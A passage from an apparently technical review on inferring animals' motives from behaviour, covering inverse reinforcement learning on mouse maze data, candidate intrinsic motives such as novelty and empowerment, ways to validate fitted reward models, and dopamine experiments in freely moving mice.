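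The reward model should also predict well enough to justify its size. With one place fixed at 0, a reward map of the labyrinth's 127 places has 126 free numbers, 122 more than the four rules. The Bayesian information criterion, a common way to compare models, adds a penalty of ½ log₂ n bits for each fitted number, where n is the number of decisions. With 10,000 decisions, the penalty for the extra numbers is about 810 bits, so the map would have to reduce the uncertainty about each turn by at least 0.08 bits more than the rules do. The detailed habit model reduces it by about 0.22 bits more than the rules, so a reward map could outperform the rules and still predict worse than a better model of habits. Testing on held-out trips can replace the formula, because a model with too many numbers tends to predict new trips badly.

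It is often more informative to combine the two models than to make them compete. If h(s′|s) is the probability that the turning rules give to moving from s to s′, with the last move counted as part of s, the combined model is

π(s′|s) ∝ h(s′|s) exp V(s′)

Yamaguchi and colleagues' worm model has this form, but uses the worm's momentum instead of the turning rules. If V is the same everywhere, behaviour depends only on the rules.

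Suppose the rules give a mouse a 50% chance of turning left, 33% of turning right and 17% of going back. If the right branch is worth 1 more than the others, the chances become 32%, 57% and 11%. A model without h would treat the difference between the original 50% and 33% as a preference, and value the left branch ln(50/33), or about 0.4, more than the right.

The researcher can then fit the model with the rules alone, with V alone and with both, and compare how well each version predicts held-out trips. If adding V to the rules improves the predictions, where the mouse is going matters in addition to its turning habits. If adding the rules to V improves them, the original reward map probably included some habits as if they were motives. The rewards should have few free parameters, such as one for each of a handful of places, so that they cannot just reproduce the habits.

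If the models still predict equally well, more data from the same conditions will not help much. The researcher has to change something, such as the route to the water, and the change should be new to the animal. Rawat and Rust note that a reduced-form model can predict the effects of some changes if the past record contains enough similar ones. A habit model fitted to both thirsty and well-watered mice might therefore predict the effect of thirst without representing any desire for water.

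## Testing for curiosity and other named intrinsic motives

Even when a reward model predicts behaviour better than a habit model, the motive may not be curiosity, because a new place could be attractive for many other reasons. In the 1950s, psychologists found that rats would learn to choose the arm of a maze that led to a large box full of wooden blocks, and some attributed this to a drive to explore. Judson Brown questioned this explanation in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961). The box was roomier than the maze, so the rats may have wanted to escape confinement or to run, which rats find rewarding. Rats that sniffed at the blocks may have been looking for food, since laboratory food often comes in rectangular pellets the colour of wood.

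Brown also thought the explanation was circular, because the only evidence for a drive was the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Researchers inferred a curiosity drive if a rat approached a strange object, and fear if it stayed away.

These objections suggest some controls. The new place should be no larger than the old one, and the animal should have had no chance to associate anything in it with food. The researcher should define novelty without looking at the behaviour, for example by counting earlier exposures. Brown cites an experiment in which Chapman and Levy (1957) controlled for space and still found novelty rewarding, although the effect disappeared when the animals were hungry. If the suspected reward is an event, such as a light coming on, the animal's own action should produce it. Otherwise the event may simply make the animal more active.

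### Puzzles, views and lights

Harry Harlow's monkeys got better at taking puzzles apart with practice, even though they received no food for it. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia review, describes a related test in which monkeys faced a board with pairs of metal screw eyes, one red and one green. Only the red ones came out, and a monkey that picked one could handle it for several seconds. Within a few sessions, the monkeys reached mostly for red. Both colours were equally available to touch, so a general urge to touch things cannot explain the preference.

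Robert Butler tested whether a view could be a reward. He put a monkey in a dim box with one blue and one yellow door. The blue door was always unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to choose blue, and most kept opening the door for hours. They opened it more often the longer they had first spent (two, four or eight hours) in a box with nothing to see. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, the sight of a toy train was a stronger incentive than the sight of a bowl of fruit, which is hard to explain if the monkeys were opening the door to look for food.

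The simplest of these rewards was a change in lighting. In *The conditioning of a lever touching response in the albino mouse*, Kish (1952) used a dim light to train mice to touch a lever. *Using light to establish habits in laboratory mice* (2026) tested the same idea with green light and better controls. Mice learned to press when pressing turned on the light, but not when they received the same amount of light at random, so the light did not work merely by making them alert. Mice pressed about half as much for a dim red light that gave off similar heat, so warmth was not the main attraction.

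Even so, the light may not have made the mice curious. Among the mice that pressed most, seeing the light beforehand reduced pressing by less than 15%. A mouse that wanted information should have lost interest in a green light it had already seen many times. The result fits better with a liking for light, or with a habit that continued after its original motive was gone.

### The drive-reduction reply

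Many psychologists of the period followed Clark Hull in holding that rewards work by reducing a drive, such as hunger. Harlow argued that this theory is wrong because puzzles and views reward monkeys without satisfying a bodily need. Brown replied that a monkey shut in a dim box may be anxious, and that seeing other monkeys or the familiar laboratory may calm it. Monkeys would not learn to open a door to see a large dog, which is what one would expect if they were looking for reassurance.

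Brown also pointed out that a view cannot arouse a monkey's desire to open the door, because the monkey has not seen the view yet. Something must already be motivating the monkey, such as boredom, noises from the colony or an expectation of seeing something. Reinforcement learning can easily explain this behaviour, since a few successes would give the closed door a high value.

The anxiety account fits Butler's results fairly well but fits other results less well. Infant monkeys start handling objects within days of birth, and unscrewing a piece of metal does not obviously relieve confinement. Animals deprived of sight for the first months of life press for light at very high rates, although they have had no chance to learn that light goes with food or company.

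An experiment tested whether rats are attracted to novelty or only avoid what is familiar. Each rat first looked through glass doors at one black arm and one white arm of a T-shaped maze. The researchers then replaced one arm so that both were the same colour, and let the rat choose. Because the rat had just seen both colours, avoiding familiar colours should have produced no preference. Almost every rat entered the arm that had changed. This suggests that the rats were attracted to novelty, provided that colour was the only thing that had changed. If they could smell that one arm was new, they might still have been avoiding the old one.

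A supporter of drive reduction can explain these findings by adding drives to see, to handle things and to experience change, each reduced by the activity itself. Brown recognised that this would save drive reduction but abandon the link to bodily needs. It would also concede most of what Harlow wanted, since a drive that only looking can satisfy is already an intrinsic motive. The useful question is then what exactly the animal finds rewarding.

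### Six candidates

Novelty is the rarity of a situation in the agent's own experience. If the agent has met situation s on n(s) occasions out of T, and there are K possible situations, one measure is

novelty(s) = −log₂[(n(s) + 1)/(T + K)]

The 1 keeps the value finite for situations the agent has never met. Novelty falls as the agent returns to the same situation and rises slowly while the agent is elsewhere.

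Surprise is the improbability of what happened, given what the agent expected:

surprise = −log₂ p̂(s′|s,a)

Here p̂ is the agent's own prediction of the next state s′. Surprise and novelty often occur together, but a state can be novel without being surprising. For example, the owner of a locked cupboard may rarely see inside it but still know exactly what it contains.

Expected information gain is the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change:

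gain(s,a) = Σ p̂(s′|s,a) D(beliefs after seeing s′ ‖ beliefs now)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the beliefs stay the same and grows as they change. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approximation in which trying an action N times yields log(1 + N) of information in total. With base-2 logarithms, the first try yields 1 bit and the hundred-and-first about 0.01 bits.

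Learning progress is the recent fall in the agent's prediction error e:

progress = e(earlier) − e(now)

An agent makes no learning progress on an activity it has mastered or on one it cannot learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes following learning progress as a rule that takes little computation and keeps people from wasting effort on activities they cannot learn, while still drawing them to difficult ones they can.

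Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, splits it into two parts: the agent should be able to reach many different states, and each action should have a predictable result. An agent in the middle of a grid with four reliable moves has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

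Path occupancy comes from Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Their agent tries to keep doing varied things for as long as possible, and its return is

G = −Σ γᵗ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ)^α p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)^β]

The weight α rewards the agent for varying its actions, and β rewards it for entering situations whose outcomes vary by themselves. On average, each step is worth α times the entropy of the agent's choice plus β times the entropy of what follows.

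When α is 1 and β is 0, this agent is the same as the maximum-entropy IRL agent with every reward set to 0. The entropy bonus could therefore itself be a motive, and a reward map fitted with it describes what an animal wants in addition to variety.

### Three rooms

Suppose an agent can choose between three rooms, each with four buttons and a screen that can show eight pictures found in no other room. In the familiar room, each button always brings up its own picture, and the agent has pressed each button 100 times. The agent has never been in the other two rooms. The new room works the same way as the familiar one, while in the noisy room each press of any button brings up one of the eight pictures at random.

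The agent predicts pictures from its own counts of them, starting as if it had already seen each one once. The table gives scores in bits, with each group listing the familiar, new and noisy rooms in that order.

| Candidate | At first | Agent prefers | After 100 presses of every button | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the pictures | 2.1, 8.7, 8.7 | New or noisy | 3.6, 3.6, 4.6 | Noisy |
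| Surprise | 0.1, 3.0, 3.0 | New or noisy | 0.1, 0.1, 3.0 | Noisy |
| Expected information gain | 0.01, 1, 1 | New or noisy | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | None |
| Learning progress from one press | 0, 0.8, 0 | New | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Empowerment, as experienced | 2, 0, 0 | Familiar | 2, 2, 0 | Familiar or new |
| Path occupancy, α = 1, β = 0 | 2, 2, 2 | None | 2, 2, 2 | None |
| Path occupancy, α = 1, β = 0.3 | 2, 2, 2.9 | Noisy | 2, 2, 2.9 | Noisy |

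A surprise-seeking agent stays in the noisy room forever, because random pictures never become predictable. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that seeks information gain eventually loses interest, because once it has learned that the pictures are equally likely, it has nothing more to learn. Learning progress distinguishes the new room from the noisy one after very few presses, but the agent has to try both rooms first.

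The result for novelty depends on what counts as a situation. Presses are divided among eight pictures in the noisy room and four in each of the others, so each noisy picture stays half as common, and 1 bit more novel, however long the agent continues. If each room counted as a single situation, all three would end up equally familiar. When researchers code an animal's behaviour, how finely they divide situations can therefore determine whether novelty-seeking predicts an attraction to noise.

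The empowerment scores are based on the assumption, taken from Lidayan's group, that an untried action could lead anywhere, so an agent that sought only control would stay in the familiar room. The path occupancy scores are for an agent that already knows how each room works.

A fixed reward map cannot represent the candidates in the first four rows. It assigns the new room one number for the whole recording, but the novelty of the room's pictures falls from 8.7 to 3.6 and its learning progress from 0.8 to 0. The best single number would be a kind of average, and would be lower for a long recording than for a short one of the same animal. A fixed map can represent empowerment and path occupancy, because neither changes with further visits once the agent knows its environment.

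Adding the agent's history to the state would solve the problem in principle. But for the labyrinth, even recording only whether the mouse has visited each of the 127 places would require 2¹²⁷ (about 10³⁸) combinations. It is much easier to calculate each place's novelty from the recorded path as the night goes on.

### People and the noisy TV

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a noisy TV into a task for people. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by choosing one of three disks under each picture. Six pictures formed a path towards the goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and 50 formed a random zone. One disk at the fourth picture on the path led into the random zone. Within the zone, two of the disks under each picture led to another random picture, and the third always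 led back to the path.

Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice the path led everybody to the same one, whose value varied from person to person. The researchers analysed data from 57 of the 63 participants. That goal was worth 2 francs to 21 of them, 3 francs to 19 and 4 francs to 17. People with the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a more valuable one, while people with the 4-franc goal had no reason to, because they had already found the most valuable.

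People searched longer after finding the goal when it was worth less, and they spent more of that time in the random zone. The 2-franc group searched for about as long before the fifth goal as before the second. An ideal information seeker would have worked out that the zone was random and spent less time there. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the zone, although doing so could not earn them money.

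Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted models that learned about money and an intrinsic reward in parallel. They concluded that novelty was the dominant intrinsic drive and that its influence depended on hope of a better prize. Their fitted novelty-seeking model reproduced the main patterns in 1,500 simulated participants, though they point out that this only confirms the fit after the fact.

The argument against information gain depends on participants having understood the random zone. When people drew a map of the network at the end, 30 of the 57 got the whole path from the traps to the goal right, but only 28% drew the link between the path and the one random picture they were shown. The researchers reasonably suggest that others had forgotten that picture or thought the link unimportant. But anyone who had not realised that all 50 pictures were equivalent could have kept visiting them for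 information. The zone was also a plausible place for the 2-franc group to look for the missing prizes, so that group's long searches are weaker evidence of an intrinsic motive than the shorter searches by people with 4 francs.

*Novelty is not surprise* (2021) used a similar task, with traps and a goal that people knew existed but did not know how to reach. Novelty-seeking explained their choices better than random exploration, initial optimism about untried actions, or a search for surprise or uncertainty. According to the paper, a different instruction could change the result; for example, people asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty.

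### When people choose what to learn

Learning progress has more support in experiments where people choose between activities with no hidden prize. Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among learning activities and found evidence that people monitored both their learning progress and their percentage of correct answers. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) separates the decision to leave an environment from the choice of where to go next. People tended to stay while their prediction errors were falling and to leave when the improvement slowed. Both novelty and expected progress affected where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* found that both also matter to young children.

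These results are consistent with the long searches in the random zone, where people were looking for money and a new picture might have been a prize. But they make it risky to assume that a motive inferred from one task also drives behaviour in another. If people choose where to go based on novelty and how long to stay based on learning progress, researchers who record only one of these choices will find only one motive.

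Other motives can also confound these tests. In *Leveling up fun* (2025), learning progress affected how long people played games, but so did how difficult they expected the games to be and a liking for success. The second experiment therefore varied difficulty and points independently, and the points were worth nothing outside the game. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (2014), people given no instructions or rewards generally moved from easy games to harder ones, as someone trying to learn should. But they also sampled the hardest games even when these were far beyond their skills, which looks more like wanting to know what games were available.

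Some of the evidence for empowerment comes from games with many possible inventions. According to Lidayan's group, Brändle and colleagues found that adults playing an alchemy game created the elements that opened up the most new combinations. Lidayan's group compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and artificial agents in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft with no stated objective. People played for up to 20 minutes, with adults averaging more than 2,700 actions and children more than 1,300. For each reward function, the group trained 13 agents for a million steps each.

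Adults who achieved more in the game also scored higher on entropy (the variety of states they visited), information gain and empowerment. Children who achieved more scored higher on entropy and empowerment, but not reliably on information gain. The researchers suggest that children may have tried many actions that had no effect, which count towards information gain but don't help them progress in the game.

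Correlations like these are weak evidence about motives, because a skilled player will visit more states and gain more control whatever the reason for playing. The artificial agents rewarded for information gain scored higher on empowerment than the children did, although nobody had rewarded them for empowerment. Those rewarded for entropy ended with less entropy than the other trained agents. An agent's score on a measure therefore does not show whether the agent was seeking what it measures.

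### From a candidate to a fitted weight

A better test gives each candidate a chance to explain individual choices. In IRL, the observer can write the reward as a weighted sum whose terms change with experience:

rₜ(s,a) = θ₁·water(s) + θ₂·noveltyₜ(s) + θ₃·gainₜ(s,a)

To fit the weights, the observer replays the recording step by step and calculates each term from what the animal had experienced up to that moment. The rest of the fit works as it does for a reward map. Unlike a map, the fitted weights can predict behaviour in places the animal has not yet visited.

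The observer also has to decide whether to model the animal as knowing that novelty wears off. If the model treats current novelty as permanent, a new corridor provides a reward on every future step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is worth ten times as much as a single reward. If the mouse expects the corridor to be interesting only once, the fitted novelty weight could be as little as a tenth of the true one.

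Correlated candidate motives cause a problem that is harder to fix. On the agent's first choice among the three rooms, novelty, surprise and information gain are all low for the familiar room and equally high for the other two. If the agent behaves as though an unvisited room were worth 2 more than the familiar one, the observer can explain this by a weight of 0.3 on novelty, 0.7 on surprise or 2.0 on information gain, or by any mixture of these, since they all predict the same choice.

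Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlation still makes their estimated weights imprecise. With two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each weight grows roughly by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.95, the factor is about 10, so the observer needs about ten times as much data for the same precision. Fitting the model to one half of a recording may then give most of the weight to novelty, while fitting it to the other half favours information gain, even though the predictions hardly differ. Before interpreting the weights, researchers should report how strongly the features are correlated and refit the model to different parts of the data.

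Changing the environment is usually more efficient. A noisy room separates information gain from surprise, but it may not separate surprise from novelty, since both can stay high there. Separating those two requires a place that the animal rarely visits but can predict perfectly.

Novelty also falls during the night, as do thirst and energy, so a fitted weight on novelty may partly reflect tiredness. An experimenter can separate the two by introducing a new object late in the session. *Stimulation Drives* reports that rats lose interest in an object within minutes and regain it at once when something else appears, which tiredness cannot explain. The fit should also include turning habits, because a simulated mouse that only followed the labyrinth mice's four turning rules would appear to seek novelty.

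A fitted weight also measures the appeal of exploring minus its drawbacks. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) found that expecting more effort did not change how curious people were. If they still avoided the more laborious questions, a model without a term for effort would underestimate their curiosity about those questions.

### Could one principle be enough?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that path occupancy underlies both curiosity and the search for food. They simulated an agent in four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step used energy, and the agent died when its energy ran out. It received no reward for eating, but death would have prevented any further varied behaviour, so it went straight to the food when its energy was low. Otherwise it roamed all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time, and an agent that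 moved at random died before it had seen much.

A single principle can therefore produce behaviour that an observer would attribute to two motives. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that only their measure meets a few natural conditions, for example that rarer paths count for more and that occupancy adds up over time. The proof shows how to measure path occupancy if an agent seeks it, but does not show that animals do.

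The labyrinth provides a test because each of its outermost junctions has three exits, two to dead ends and one back towards the rest of the maze. A mouse in a dead end has only one way to go, so an agent that maximizes the variety of its actions should avoid dead ends. If each move is one step, γ is 0.9, α is 1 and β is 0, the formula predicts that the agent will enter a dead end on about 36% of its choices at these junctions, compared with 67% for random turning. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice coming from the direction of the exit went forward more often than chance, and at an outermost junction going forward leads to a dead end. This is also hard to explain by empowerment, since a dead end offers no control over where to go next.

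The model may have counted too few actions, since a mouse in a dead end can still sniff, rear and groom. But if the actions can be redefined whenever the principle fails, the principle predicts very little. A fair test would fix the definitions of the states and actions and the values of α, β and γ in one maze, then use them in another.

The rapid loss of interest in new objects is a more general problem for path occupancy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues contrast their agent with ones that seek novelty or try to reduce prediction errors, because their agent's interest in a situation does not depend on experience. Once the agent knows what it can do with an object, the object should therefore be as attractive on the tenth day as on the first if it still offers the same actions. Novelty and information gain predict the decline but do not easily explain other preferences. For example, monkeys watch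 a film for longer if it is in focus, in colour and the right way up, even when the content is the same.

Several mechanisms could still serve one function. Baldassarre argues that intrinsic motives help an animal acquire knowledge and skills it can use later, whether the brain does this by tracking novelty, competence or something else. Evolution could have produced several rough rules that usually lead to useful learning. In that case, no single formula should fit every choice, and different rules might govern when an animal sets out, where it goes and when it stops. A single mechanism would be more plausible if one set of fitted weights predicted all three decisions in the same animals.

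## Checking an inferred motive against new behaviour and brain signals

Researchers choose the rewards that best fit the recorded behaviour, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that those rewards are the animal's motives. They learn more by testing the rewards on data not used in the fit. They have four main ways to do this, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Check | What the model must get right | What can still pass |
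|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | The next action, under the same conditions | Equivalent rewards and tables of habits |
| Recovery from simulated data | Rewards that the researcher gave a simulated animal | A method whose assumptions real animals violate |
| Generated behaviour | Features of long stretches of behaviour that the fit ignored | A detailed model of habits |
| Intervention | Behaviour after the researcher changes something | Rewards that are wrong in ways the change does not expose |

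### What a held-out score measures

For the first check, the researcher fits the model to most of the recording, typically 80%, and calculates the average log-likelihood of the actions in the rest. Values closer to zero are better. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) used this check in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* to compare two models of the thirsty labyrinth mice. Their own model, PRISM, uses a small neural network to estimate from the mouse's path which of several reward functions is active at each step. In the other model, SWIRL, switches between modes depend on the mouse's location. PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL −0.73, which means they typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of 52% and 48%. Both models found water, home and explore modes, so PRISM's better score did not change the account of what the mice wanted.

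A held-out score also cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, however much data the researcher holds out. If the held-out stretches come from the same mice and the same night as the training data, the score provides little evidence about other animals. Holding out whole mice better tests whether a motive is common to the species.

A prediction of an action should use only what happened before it. Ke and colleagues score SWIRL this way, working forwards through each trajectory. In PRISM, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If Sheng and colleagues used the same input for scoring, the network's choice of mode could depend on the action that the mode was supposed to predict.

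For example, suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and a model has two modes, one that turns left 90% of the time and one that turns right 90% of the time. A prediction made without knowing the turn gives each direction a 50% chance and scores −0.69. A network that is given the turn first can pick the matching mode every time and score −0.11. PRISM's penalties on rapid switching would reduce this advantage but not remove it, so its lead of 0.08 over SWIRL is hard to interpret.

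### How many modes and how much memory

Researchers usually choose the number of modes by adding them until the held-out score levels off. In the labyrinth, PRISM's score rose with each added mode and began to level off at four. Sheng and colleagues still chose three, because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and a third mode could cover exploration. They also wanted to compare their results with SWIRL's, for which Ke and colleagues had preferred three modes to four for simplicity, so the two studies did not arrive at three independently.

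Scores can keep rising because extra modes make up for things the model leaves out. For instance, if half the mice tended to explore the left side of the maze and half the right, a second explore mode would improve the predictions by separating the two groups of mice, not by identifying another motive. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether every mouse uses every mode. They can also refit the model from different random starting points to see whether it recovers the same reward maps.

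Giving a model more memory can also improve its score without changing the interpretation, as happened when SWIRL's rewards depended on more of the labyrinth mice's previous places. A mouse that moves at every step can produce 252 sequences of two places, 626 of three and 1,488 of four, so a longer memory gives the model much more detail. That detail helps to predict single turns within a mode, but the modes themselves depend on where the mouse ends up over many steps, which a short memory is enough to show.

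The improvement from adding memory may come mostly from habits, since Rosenberg and colleagues' habit model of the same mice also used about three previous places. A researcher studying motives can therefore stop adding memory once the modes and maps are stable, even if the score is still rising.

### Simulated animals that break the rules

Testing a method on simulated animals that behave exactly as it assumes shows only whether the fitting works. A simulation is more informative when the simulated animals violate an assumption that real animals might also violate.

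Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that became frustrated. It headed for one corner of a 25-square grid, and a hidden counter rose by one whenever the agent hit a barrier. The agent's chance of giving up and heading for the opposite corner was 15% after one barrier, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. The counter returned to zero after each switch. This behaviour violated multi-intention inverse Q-learning's assumption that the chance of switching never depends on what happened earlier.

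That method predicted held-out choices almost as well as PRISM did. But the rewards it inferred for the agent that had given up were less accurate, which the prediction scores did not show. Acting on those rewards would have earned less of the true reward. The test was easier for PRISM because its network can learn to keep count of barriers. A test that challenged PRISM would need a simulated agent that breaks one of PRISM's assumptions, for example by pursuing two goals at once.

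Ke and colleagues scrambled SWIRL's simulated data, but adding random errors in this way is a weaker challenge because it adds noise without consistently biasing the fit towards any particular wrong answer. A real mouse that keeps walking forwards out of habit departs from the model in the same way thousands of times, and this habit can appear in the fitted model as a reward.

### Letting the model run

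A researcher can also let the fitted model choose its own actions for a long stretch and compare the result with real behaviour. This can reveal small errors that barely affect a held-out score but add up over many actions. For example, the route to the labyrinth's water port has six junctions. A model that turns correctly at each junction with 95% probability completes 74% of its trips without an error, close to the 75% that real mice achieved late in the night. At 90% per turn, only 53% of trips are error-free, although the average log-likelihood is only 0.05 lower.

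The comparison should include features that the fit did not use, such as the time between drinks or the number of places visited before going home. Long simulations like those of Jha and colleagues test the whole model, including its assumptions about switching and errors. They do not test the rewards separately, because a detailed table of habits can also generate realistic paths.

Interventions are more demanding. Researchers keep the fitted rewards fixed, change the maze or the animal's thirst, and predict the new behaviour before observing it. The most useful changes are those for which a reward model and a habit model predict different behaviour. Researchers can also intervene in the brain if they know which signal to change.

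### Dopamine in an empty arena

Dopamine is an obvious chemical signal to check an inferred motive against. In trained tasks, brief changes in dopamine carry information about rewards and strengthen the actions that led to them. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) asked whether dopamine does something similar when there is no task.

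Researchers recorded 14 mice exploring an empty, dark arena for half an hour at a time. They measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that helps to assemble natural sequences of movement, using a sensor protein that glowed more brightly when dopamine was present and an optical fibre that picked up the light. MoSeq divided the mice's movements into 37 common syllables, which lasted a median of 0.4 seconds.

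Dopamine rose briefly with nearly every syllable. The size of the rise varied between performances of the same syllable, did not indicate which syllable the mouse was performing, and was only weakly related to how the mouse moved.

To judge the size of these rises, the researchers gave six mildly hungry mice pieces of chocolate at unpredictable times. Dopamine rose by an average of 2.36 standard deviations when the mice began to eat, compared with 2.12 for the spontaneous rises. The chocolate figure comes from only ten rises and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the two kinds of rise are similar in size but not necessarily equal.

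Syllables that came with more dopamine were more common. When a syllable coincided with an unusually large rise in dopamine, the mouse used that syllable more often over the next several minutes, and its behaviour was less predictable for the next few seconds. Dopamine in the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum did not predict later syllable use.

### Stimulating one syllable at a time

These correlations could have arisen because something else affected both dopamine and behaviour. Markowitz and colleagues therefore released dopamine artificially. They used 20 mice whose dopamine neurons responded to light and 12 controls whose dopamine neurons did not. Software switched on a light in the striatum for a quarter of a second on 75% of the occasions when it detected a chosen target syllable. The researchers had calibrated the light in other mice so that it released about as much dopamine as a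 typical spontaneous rise. They tested six target syllables per mouse, each with a day of baseline recording, a day of stimulation and a follow-up day.

The stimulated mice used their target syllables more. A randomly chosen stimulated mouse had an 82% chance of showing a larger increase than a randomly chosen control. But the effect was far from universal. Only nine mice counted as learners, meaning their average increase was larger than any control's. The increase persisted after the stimulation stopped, and other syllables did not become more common.

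The light did not make the mice start a movement or change the one they were making. In another test with five mice, the researchers used the light only for the fastest or slowest performances of a syllable, and the mice later performed it faster or more slowly, respectively. Dopamine therefore affected the mice's later behaviour more than their behaviour at the time.

As a further check, the group built a model that predicts syllables from past dopamine and used it to estimate how much extra dopamine per flash would best account for the mice's choices. The estimate closely matched the amount that the light released in their calibration measurements. The correlation between predicted and actual syllable use was a modest 0.20, but it fell to 0.04 when the researchers shifted the dopamine record in time.

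Finally, Markowitz and colleagues trained a simulated agent that treated dopamine as reward and learned which syllable to choose next. Its preferences came to resemble the mice's actual transitions. The agent learned from the mice's own sequences, which could explain some of the resemblance. But the resemblance was weaker when the dopamine signal was shuffled in time, and an agent that chose its own syllables gave similar results. They conclude that mice compose their behaviour as if to maximise dopamine.

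### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

The simulated agent started with dopamine and predicted behaviour, whereas Ke and colleagues inferred rewards from the syllables alone and then compared them with dopamine. In modes 1 and 4 of SWIRL's five modes for these data, the inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48. Squaring these correlations shows that the rewards accounted for 16% and 23% of the variation in those levels.

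The statistical significance of these correlations depends on how many independent values they are based on. The nine syllables allow 72 transitions from one to another. With 72 independent values, chance would produce a correlation above 0.23 or below −0.23 only 5% of the time. If dopamine mainly differed between the nine syllables, whatever came before them, there would be only about nine independent values. The threshold would then be about 0.67, and neither correlation would be significant.

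Mode 1 rewarded some transitions into a pause while still allowing other behaviour, and mode 4 rewarded sniffing. The agreement with dopamine was evidently weaker in the other three modes. Two of these, modes 3 and 5, were the pausing modes that became more common as the mice slowed down. A tired mouse may pause without finding it rewarding, but a model in which rewards drive every action has to represent tiredness as a reward for pausing. This would explain the weaker agreement in modes 3 and 5, but not in mode 2, which discouraged pausing and grooming.

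The dopamine data could not show whether the overall level fell as the mice slowed down, because the researchers had rescaled the signal relative to the surrounding 20 seconds. This corrected for fading of the sensor but also removed any slow change in dopamine.

Even the stronger correlations are hard to interpret. Markowitz and colleagues had already found that syllables accompanied by more dopamine were more common. Inferred reward also tends to be higher for syllables the animal uses more often, so it would probably correlate somewhat with dopamine even if the mice were not pursuing rewards.

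Potential shaping causes a further problem, because equivalent rewards can correlate very differently with the same signal. Take the mouse that enters a maze 80% of the time and stays there 60% of the time. Suppose its dopamine level is 2 whenever it enters or stays in the maze and 1 whenever it leaves or stays in the cage. The rewards with V = 0 in the maze have a correlation of 0.86 with this signal and those with V = 5 have one of −0.57, yet both predict the mouse's choices perfectly. SWIRL's figures of 0.40 and 0.48 therefore depend partly on which equivalent solution the program reached.

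All four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out syllables better than a switching model without rewards, which Ke and colleagues take as a sign that learning rewards helps. But rewards on transitions can reproduce any table of habits, so the simplest version of SWIRL can describe exactly the same behaviour as the model without rewards, and its better score must come from the fitting procedure. Discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7 did, however, give very similar rewards.

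### What dopamine might be signalling

A match between inferred rewards and dopamine activity supports the inference only if dopamine signals reward. Long and Masmanidis (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, review the evidence that dopamine affects both learning and movement. Learning requires a lasting change in the brain, while starting a movement requires a rapid, reversible one, usually within a second. The same burst of dopamine could cause either change, so researchers can't determine its function from a recording unless they also know how it affects the striatum.

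Good evidence supports a role for dopamine in learning. In one experiment, artificial dopamine release made animals learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored as redundant. In another, dopamine strengthened connections in the striatum only if it arrived within two seconds after the input from other neurons. The evidence on movement is more mixed. Stimulating dopamine fibres in the striatum could make a resting mouse run, but the size and timing of the effect varied considerably between sessions.

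Long and Masmanidis conclude that natural dopamine signals contribute more to learning than to moment-to-moment movement. The arena experiments fit this view, because stimulation at natural levels changed later choices without starting movements. A stronger stimulus lasting three seconds did make mice move faster, so some earlier effects on movement may have come from unnaturally strong stimulation.

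Even a learning signal need not be a reward. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected. For an animal that already knows the value of each state, the error after an action with a predictable result is

δ = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

In maximum-entropy IRL, the right-hand side is equal to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the animal takes that action. This holds for every equivalent reward function, because a change in V cancels the accompanying change in r. The prediction-error theory thus removes the shaping problem, but it also makes the reward function unnecessary. If a mouse goes from sniffing to grooming 5% of the time, the predicted error is ln 0.05, or −3.0, and a simple count of transitions would give the same answer. (If the animal also experienced the model's entropy bonus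 as a reward, the error would always be zero.)

Markowitz and colleagues suggest that dopamine might instead signal an action prediction error, meaning that the animal has done something unexpected in the circumstances. This signal should be larger for rarer actions, so it would follow −log π(a|s), the opposite pattern. Dopamine might also carry out a plan made elsewhere in the motor system, or reflect unexpected sensations. The brain might mistake random fluctuations for reward, but they consider this unlikely because the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way during each session. In their simulations, treating dopamine as reward worked better than treating it as a reward prediction error, but they note that other versions of the prediction-error model also fit the data.

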